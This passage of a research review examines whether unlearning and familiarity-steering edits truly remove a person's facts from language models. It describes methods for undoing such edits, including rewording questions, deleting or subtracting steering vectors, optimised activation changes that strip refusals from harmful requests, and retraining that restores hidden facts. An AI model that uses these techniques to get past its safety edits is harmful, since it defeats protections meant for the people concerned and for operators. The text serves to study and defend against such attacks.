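A test that needs no decoder, and no copy of the model from before unlearning, would be much easier to use. Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Ignorance*, propose one that compares a question with an anonymised version of itself. They replace "Harry Potter" with "Alex Ryden" and "Hogwarts" with "Crystal Academy", for example, in both the question and its answer. For question $i$ they compute

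$$\Delta v_i = h(q_i) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} h\bigl(a_i^{(k)}\bigr)$$

where $h$ is the model's internal state averaged over all tokens in a layer, $q_i$ is the original text and the $a_i^{(k)}$ are anonymised versions. The subtraction should cancel the wording and leave what the real names contribute. If the model knows the topic, these differences should point in similar directions, and if it doesn't, they should scatter.

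The researchers split the questions into ten batches, average the differences in each batch and measure how much the ten average directions vary. One measure is the mean squared distance between pairs of directions, which equals $2 - 2\bar{c}$, where $\bar{c}$ is the average cosine between them. In Llama 3 8B, this distance was 0.42 for Harry Potter and 1.27 for TOFU's invented authors, so the average cosines were 0.79 and 0.37.

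The test used 96 questions about Harry Potter and 100 about invented authors, in ten chat models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. All nine main scores separated the two groups of questions. The largest effect size was 21.5, meaning that the group averages were 21.5 standard deviations apart, but the researchers had picked the layer that maximised the separation for each score. The distance score's effect size was 18.9 with the layer picked this way, 3.0 at a fixed depth of 80% of the layers, and only 0.74 in another appendix analysis of nine models, where the difference was not statistically significant. At one common layer, two Qwen models gave the opposite result on the score that had reached 21.5.

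The meaning of the separation is also unclear. The models answered only 4% to 32% of the Harry Potter questions correctly, so the scores may reflect familiarity with the names more than knowledge of the facts. The choice of questions could also affect the scores. The Harry Potter questions concern one fictional world with recurring characters, whereas 100 random TOFU questions would cover about 80 different authors. Differences between 80 real authors and their replacements might scatter too, even if the model knew them all. Twenty questions about one invented author would be a fairer comparison.

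Peleg and colleagues then applied five unlearning methods to three chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, targeting Harry Potter, Star Wars and William Shakespeare. Across 44 or 45 edited models, they checked whether the scores predicted how well attackers could recover the material.

| Attack | Best predictor | Correlation with recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Five worked examples in the prompt | Scatter of the batch directions | −0.51 |
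| An optimised string of nonsense added to the question | Average similarity of the unsubtracted states | −0.51 |
| Steering back towards the real names | Scatter of the individual differences | +0.48 |

More scatter goes with less recovery in the first row, as the theory predicts, but with more recovery in the last row. The researchers suggest that a scattered state gives a steering attack more directions to exploit, but they didn't test this. The worked examples also produced almost no gain on average under any method, so there was little recovery to predict.

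One result supports suppression more directly. After gradient ascent, which trains the model to make the text to be forgotten less likely, Llama 3 8B reproduced none of that text, but its scatter barely changed from the original model's.

Steering could distort this measure. If the engineer steers only when the real name appears, every difference $\Delta v_i$ gains roughly the same multiple of $d$. This makes the differences point in more similar directions, so the model would seem to contain more knowledge of the person than before. If the engineer also steers the anonymised versions, the addition cancels at the edited layer, so steering does not change the score there.

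### The missing experiment

A direct test would start with 100 people about whom an open chat model, such as Llama 3.1 8B, answers nearly every question correctly. They should range from the very famous to people with only a few web pages about them. Each needs attributes that fall into categories, such as profession, country of birth and decade of birth, so that a probe trained on other people can predict them.

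Three edits would cover the main possibilities:

- Adding the unknown-entity direction at the published strength.
- Setting a class-mean direction to the value it has for unknown names.
- Orthogonalising the weights against the known-entity direction.

Each edit also needs a control that makes a change of the same size in a random direction. Probes trained on a few thousand other people would then test for the attributes at the name token and at the end of the prompt, in every layer from the edit onwards. The logit lens, state copying and forced choice would use the same 100 people.

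The hardest part is the comparison group. The ideal is a second model that never saw any document about the 100 people, which might be affordable if the model is very small. Peleg and colleagues used invented authors because of the cost. A cheaper substitute is a set of real but obscure people with similar names and the same mix of attributes, about whom the model gets every question wrong. If $a$ is a probe's accuracy, the result is the share of the original knowledge that remains:

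$$\text{retained share} = \frac{a_{\text{edited}} - a_{\text{never trained}}}{a_{\text{original}} - a_{\text{never trained}}}$$

Suppose a probe identifies the profession of 90% of the people before the edit and 85% after it, and 40% of a comparison group from names alone. The retained share is $(85-40)/(90-40) = 0.9$, even if the model abstains on every question. With 100 people, an accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so the experiment could distinguish a retained share of 0.9 from 0.3 but not from 0.8.

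If the retained share were high at the name token while forced-choice accuracy fell to chance, the edit would have stopped the model from retrieving the attributes. If the share fell steadily in the layers after the edit, that would suggest the edit also disturbs the attributes.

### Does it matter if no user can reach them?

One could object that this doesn't matter, because disclosure is what usually harms a person, and a pattern in a vector that nobody reads discloses nothing. Training a probe for Jordan's profession requires the model's internal states and a list of other people's professions, so it would be far easier to look him up.

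The objection is strong when the operator keeps the weights private, applies the edit to every request and returns only text. But if users can see token probabilities, they can run a forced-choice test themselves.

The edit also has to cover every way of asking. Paraphrases got past many of the edits to GPT-J, and indirect prompts sometimes got past ERUF. Asking the same question repeatedly can also recover the information. In the TOFU experiment by Reisizadeh and colleagues, RMU lowered the score for correct answers from 26.7 to 17.4 when the model gave one reply. When they looked for a correct answer among 64 random replies, the score was 96.7, higher than the original model's 84.3. Patil and colleagues point out that someone who asked for their work address to be deleted probably wouldn't be satisfied if it appeared among a handful of candidate answers.

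An attribute can have an effect without appearing in the model's text. Suppose an employer uses the model to rank job applicants, and the model has a stored association between one of them and a criminal case. It might claim not to know the applicant and still rank them lower. No experiment described here tested this. The objection holds only if the hidden attribute also has no influence on the model's other decisions about the person.

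## How easily is the suppression undone?

How easily someone can undo the suppression depends on their access to the model. A user of a hosted chatbot can only send prompts. Someone who runs the model on their own computer can also read and change its activations or retrain its weights. Some companies let customers fine-tune a hosted model without giving them access to its activations.

The table is mostly inference, because none of the familiarity experiments hid a known person and then tried to undo the edit.

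| Edit | Against prompts alone | Against changes to activations | Against retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering at runtime | Holds for direct questions while the operator keeps it on | Fails, because the person can leave it out | Fails, and no retraining is necessary |
| Weights orthogonalised against the known-entity direction | Holds for direct questions, if the edit works at all | Probably fails, because the person can add the direction back | Untested, but probably fails |
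| Trained change, such as LUNAR or ERUF | Holds for many questions but not all | Often leaves facts that a decoder can read | Usually fails, with some exceptions |

An edit also has no effect on older copies. Google and Meta have already released the original weights of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, so anyone can use those instead.

### Rewording the question

A user who can only prompt the model can still ask the same question in many ways. In *Unlearning That Lasts*, Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025) counted a fact as forgotten only if the model failed on every version of a question. They used nine paraphrases and put unrelated questions and answers before each one to encourage the model to respond.

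The test covered ten famous people and used Phi-3 Mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters. A question counted as correct if the model answered at least one version of it correctly. The original model scored 78.6%. After rejection tuning, which trains a model to reply with a fixed phrase such as "I don't know", it still scored 74.8%. Rejection tuning is the simplest way to train abstention, but it hid almost nothing from a user who kept asking. The edited models scored 6 to 28 percentage points higher on this test than when each question was asked only once.

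Familiarity steering might be more robust to paraphrased questions, because it acts on the name rather than on a list of training questions. But it would still be vulnerable to questions that leave out the name.

### Leaving the edit out, or cancelling it

Steering is extra code that runs beside the model, so anyone running the weights can delete it and immediately restore the original model. They can do the same with ERUF's adapter if the developer distributes it as a separate file.

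Someone who can't easily change the program that applies the edit may still be able to cancel the edit. In the earlier two-number example, steering added $10\,(0.6, 0.8)$ to the state, moving it from $(5, 0)$ to $(11, 8)$. Subtracting the same vector before the next layer restores $(5, 0)$ exactly.

Projection is slightly harder to reverse because it discards the size of the component it removes. It turned $(5, 0)$ into $(3.2, -2.4)$, and someone reversing it would have to know that the missing amount was 3. They could estimate it from other well-known names in an unedited model. If those names average 2.8 along the direction, adding $2.8\,(0.6, 0.8)$ gives $(4.88, -0.16)$, very close to the original. The same method should work at least partly on orthogonalised weights, since steering can still add the direction that the weights can no longer write. However, orthogonalisation affects every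 layer, so restoring the direction in one place might not be enough.

A runtime edit may be adequate when a company hosts the model, because the company controls whether the edit is applied. The same edit is worthless in a public release, where anyone running the model can leave it out. Fine-tuning services are an intermediate case, because a customer's training may change how the model represents familiarity. The company's steering vector may then no longer work, so the company would have to retest the edit on each customer's version.

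### Getting around an edit that is still on

Suppressed behaviour can return even while the edit is in place. In *SAE Interventions are Unreliable*, Cui, Shen and Yang (2026) kept the edit on, held the targeted SAE latents close to their edited values, and still restored the behaviour in most cases.

They set chosen latents to fixed values and selected only the cases where this changed the model's behaviour. An optimiser then searched for a small vector $\delta$ to add to the edited state. For edits in a single layer, it could move only in directions that satisfy

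$$w_j \cdot \delta = 0$$

for every targeted latent $j$, where $w_j$ is the set of weights the SAE uses to read that latent. Moving in such a direction leaves the latent's reading unchanged. For edits across several layers, they used a local approximation of the same condition. None of their tests involved familiarity latents or forgetting a person.

| What the edit suppressed | Model | Cases restored |
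|---|---|---|
| Categories that a probe could read from biographies and product reviews | Gemma | 74.9% |
| Correct answers about hazardous biology | Gemma | 90 of 91 |
| The right name at the end of a sentence | GPT-2 Small | 37 of 37 |
| Answers to harmful requests, which the edited model refused | Gemma 2B | 23 of 24 |

In the biology test, the targeted latents did not change by the researchers' measure. In the refusal test, they changed by an average of 13% of their combined size.

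The refusal test is the closest to hiding a person, because the edit raised latents that make the model refuse, much as steering raises the unknown-entity latent to make it abstain. On a second set of harmful requests, $\delta$ removed all 43 refusals, although it was only about 5% as long as the state it changed. But removing a refusal did not always bring back the answer. Only 15 of the 24 replies in the main test and 19 of the 43 in the second resembled what the unedited model had written.

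Cui and colleagues gave the optimiser the correct answer, or the model's original reply, as its target. With such a target, an optimiser might be able to make a model choose the right option even if the model had never learned the fact. Running the same search with a wrong option as the target would help to show whether the method recovers knowledge or simply controls the output. Someone trying to learn a hidden fact about a person wouldn't know the answer in advance, but they could still search for a change that stops the model from abstaining.

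### Why other routes remain

An SAE describes only part of the model's state, and an engineer edits only a few of its latents. Holding 20 latents fixed in one layer of Gemma 2 2B constrains at most 20 of the layer's 2,304 dimensions, which leaves at least 2,284 for other signals.

Cui and colleagues split each $\delta$ in the refusal test into parts and added the parts back separately to see which ones mattered. The part that the SAE leaves unexplained removed 23 of the 24 refusals on its own. Changes in latents outside the edited set removed two, and changes in the edited latents removed none. Editing more SAE latents might therefore miss the information that restores the behaviour.

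The redundancy that Che and Li describe also makes the edit easier to undo. Restoring a single signal that marks Jordan as known might be enough, though an engineer might have to suppress every such signal to hide him.

Later layers can sometimes compensate for an edit on their own. Suppose one attention head normally copies "basketball" to the answer, and another would do the same but contributes little because the answer is already there. If an edit stops the first head from copying it, the second may contribute more. Kevin Wang and colleagues found such backup heads in GPT-2 Small in 2022, while studying the sentence-completion task in the table above. In the experiments with $\delta$, an optimiser had to find the change, so they are evidence that other routes exist but not that a model will use them without such a change.

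### Retraining restores facts

Fine-tuning can give the model a way around the suppression. It's also a good test of whether an unlearning method removed a fact or only hid it, provided the training data doesn't contain that fact.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed an early version of this test. They made a model unlearn a large group of unrelated facts, such as the years of historical events, retrained it on four-fifths of them, and tested it on the rest. Knowing when one treaty was signed doesn't help anyone guess the year of an unrelated election, so correct answers on the remaining facts should come from information still in the weights. They reported

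$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after the same retraining}}$$

and found rates of at least 88% for facts learned in pre-training, mostly in Llama 3 8B. The questions were multiple choice, so a model that had lost everything wouldn't score zero. If the original scored 80%, pure guessing among four options would give a recovery rate of about 31%.

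Another of their experiments closely resembles suppressing recognition. They taught a model the birthdays of invented people by training only the first half of its layers, then trained only the second half to hide some of those birthdays. The facts were still in the early layers, and the later ones blocked them. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays fell from 98% to 35%. After retraining on other people's birthdays, it quickly rose to 83%. A model that had never learned any of the birthdays reached at most 31% after the same kind of retraining, so nearly all of the recovery must have come from the stored facts.

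Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025) found the same problem with real people in *Erase or Hide?*. They made two 3-billion-parameter chat models unlearn facts about celebrities until the models got none of the selected questions right, then retrained them on either 10% of those facts or 1,000 ordinary instruction-following examples. The table gives accuracy on celebrity facts that were not in the retraining data.

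| Unlearning method | Llama 3.2, after some celebrity facts | Llama 3.2, after ordinary instructions | Qwen2.5, after some celebrity facts | Qwen2.5, after ordinary instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 68% | 17% | 53% | 64% |
| Gradient difference | 48% | 33% | 28% | 23% |
| RMU | 53% | 14% | 42% | 24% |
| DPO | 32% | 15% | 48% | 36% |
| NPO | 18% | 19% | 23% | 18% |
| SSIUU | 15% | 13% | 5% | 13% |

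Gradient difference is gradient ascent with additional training on the facts the model should keep. DPO trains a model to prefer one reply over another, while NPO only trains it away from the unwanted reply. SSIUU is the researchers' own method.

The lower percentages are hard to interpret. Yang and colleagues treat 33% as the level of random guessing, so a change in how the model guessed could explain most of the figures in the columns for ordinary instructions. Several values match fractions such as 13 out of 19 or 1 out of 21, which suggests that some test sets were tiny. The increases to 50% or more are much stronger evidence that facts had survived.

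To find out why they survive, the researchers estimated how much each neuron raised or lowered the probability of the forgotten answer. They multiplied the neuron's activation $h_i$ by the effect of a small change in it:

$$A_i = h_i \times \frac{\partial P(\text{answer})}{\partial h_i}$$

A neuron with a positive $A_i$ supports the answer, and one with a negative $A_i$ opposes it. In most of the unlearned models, opposition had grown much more than support had fallen, so the models had mainly learned to inhibit the fact. Adding the unknown-entity direction similarly leaves the person's attributes in place and blocks their use. A trained version of that edit would probably not be much more durable.

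Users could even reverse unlearning by accident. *BLUR* (Hu, Kale and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that tests for this and includes 200 famous people. The retraining texts for those people range from passages about films and other celebrities to car brands and meaningless filler text. Across the whole benchmark, which also mixes questions about forgotten and retained information in one prompt, existing unlearning methods did significantly worse than in their original tests.

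### Training abstention that lasts

Abstention is often considered weak evidence of forgetting. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) calls fine-tuning on "I don't know" "shallow and deceptive". It also reports that some models trained with gradient ascent kept choosing the "I don't know" option in multiple-choice questions even after the researchers replaced its text with something irrelevant. Those models seem to have learned to select an option rather than to recognise that they lacked an answer.

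But one method that trains abstention has held up well. JensUn, from Singh and colleagues, trains the model to answer "No idea" to questions about the material it should forget and to leave its other answers unchanged. They tested it in Llama 3.2 3B on 100 questions about obscure historical topics, such as the Cod Wars, with the same strict scoring across paraphrases. The table shows the results after 400 steps of unlearning.

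| Method | Accuracy after unlearning | After retraining on unrelated data | After retraining on related facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| JensUn | 1% | 3% | 3% |
| RMU | 11% | 14% | 23% |
| KL divergence | 2% | 43% | 51% |
| Gradient difference | 1% | 48% | 53% |

With only 200 steps, JensUn's result after retraining on related facts was 23%, so the length of training matters a lot. Most methods damage the model if they run for long. JensUn can run longer because its loss starts gently. If the model gives the next word of "No idea" a probability of $q$, the sizes of the gradients that push it towards that word are

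$$\text{KL: } 2(1-q), \qquad \text{JensUn: } q(1-q)\log\frac{1+q}{q}$$

At $q = 0.01$, they are 1.98 and about 0.05. But the KL version also ran for 400 steps and its facts came back, so longer training can't be the whole explanation.

JensUn also did well against retraining on some of the forgotten questions. When Singh and colleagues retrained the model on two of the five topics, accuracy on the other three rose to 5% after 200 steps and 15% after 1,000. Storing the weights at lower precision, which can expose facts that other unlearning methods hide, did not restore the answers.

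This is the strongest evidence that trained abstention can last, but it concerns historical events. JensUn also lowered accuracy on direct questions about famous people from 78.6% to 6.1%, but the researchers did not test whether retraining would reverse this. Facts about a celebrity have many more connections to the rest of a model's knowledge, and may be easier to bring back.

### When an abstention reveals the request

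Suppression can reveal that someone requested it, even when it hides every answer about a person. If a chatbot discusses every member of the 1990s Chicago Bulls except Michael Jordan, a user may well guess that the operator has suppressed information about him.

In *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models*, Au, Kurmanji and colleagues (2026) tried to recover what three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters had been made to forget with DPO, NPO and LUNAR. They had access only to the models' text replies and examples of questions the models were meant to keep answering. They correctly identified what the model had forgotten in every run with a single target. They also recovered 86% to 95% of the forgotten questions, depending on the dataset.

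Forgotten questions could be recovered even from models that did well on ordinary tests of forgetting. On the dataset of contracts between invented companies, models trained with NPO gave answers with no overlap with the correct ones, yet Au and colleagues recovered 96% of the forgotten questions. On average, they recovered 78% of the forgotten questions from models trained with LUNAR, compared with 97% for DPO and 94% for NPO. But a larger share of the questions recovered from LUNAR models were actually in the forget set (80%, compared with 59% for DPO and 53% for NPO), probably because LUNAR's abstentions are more precisely targeted.

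The questions themselves can be sensitive. If a medical chatbot declines to answer only when someone asks about a particular patient's HIV treatment, its refusal suggests there was something to hide. Removing the information clumsily could do more harm than leaving in an answer that few people would have asked for.

These results may not apply equally to everyone. The method relied on the forgotten person or company also appearing in the questions the model was meant to keep answering. If the model forgets everything about a private person, an abstention could look like its normal reply to an unfamiliar name. That should disclose much less, though the experiments didn't test it. For someone as famous as Jordan, an abstention would look strange even if the developer had retrained the model from scratch without data about him.

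### Making suppression harder to reverse

Keeping the weights private is the simplest protection. It stops users from directly changing the model to undo the suppression, but it doesn't protect against reworded prompts or the kind of disclosure just described. A company also weakens this protection if it lets users fine-tune the model.

Editing more latents does not seem to prevent recovery. When Cui and colleagues raised 20 refusal latents instead of 5, they could still remove 42 of 45 refusals. With 61 latents, they removed all 64, but only 8 of the resulting replies resembled the originals, which they attribute to general damage to the model rather than better suppression. They suggest training edits to withstand recovery attempts, or monitoring the part of the model's state that SAEs leave unexplained, but tested neither.

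Editing the layers that look up the facts is more promising. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) did this for the sport of every basketball player in its dataset, which reduced accuracy to 0.2% on the original questions and 11% on multiple-choice versions. When a more general method chose the components to edit, accuracy fell to 0% on the original questions but was still 76.7% on the multiple-choice versions. This is good evidence that the choice of layers affects how well an edit withstands a new question format, and it concerns the same kind of fact as Jordan's sport. Familiarity edits act on a different part of the process, so they would need an additional edit to get this benefit.

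Training can also discourage the model from learning to inhibit a fact instead of removing it. SSIUU adds a penalty when neurons that oppose the forgotten answer change their influence:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{unlearn}} + \lambda \sum_{i:\,A_i<0} \lVert A_i^{\text{previous}} - A_i^{\text{current}} \rVert_2$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty and the sum also runs over the forgotten questions. In the celebrity tests, it had the lowest recovery in all four columns of the table, and it's the only one of these proposals with results for retraining on facts about real people. The small test sets make the size of its advantage uncertain.

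Two other methods change the model's internal representations. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) targets their minor components, the directions that account for little of the variation in the model's states. Its models recovered less after retraining on two datasets than a baseline that had forgotten equally well. *Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs with Metamorphosis Representation Projection* (2025) uses projection, so it is more directly relevant to orthogonalising the weights. After five rounds of retraining, its models' accuracy on the forgotten material stayed below 40%, while models treated with most other methods reached about 50%. The difference is modest, since random guessing would give 35%. The material was also harmful information rather than facts about people.

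Concealing that a person asked to be forgotten is harder still. Au and colleagues propose that a model's replies about a forgotten person should be indistinguishable from its other replies, but they haven't tested a way to achieve this. They doubt that varying how the model words its abstentions would be enough, and abstaining on more questions would make the model less useful. If a model normally guesses when it doesn't know, its least conspicuous reply might be an invented biography, which a person who asked for erasure would want to avoid.
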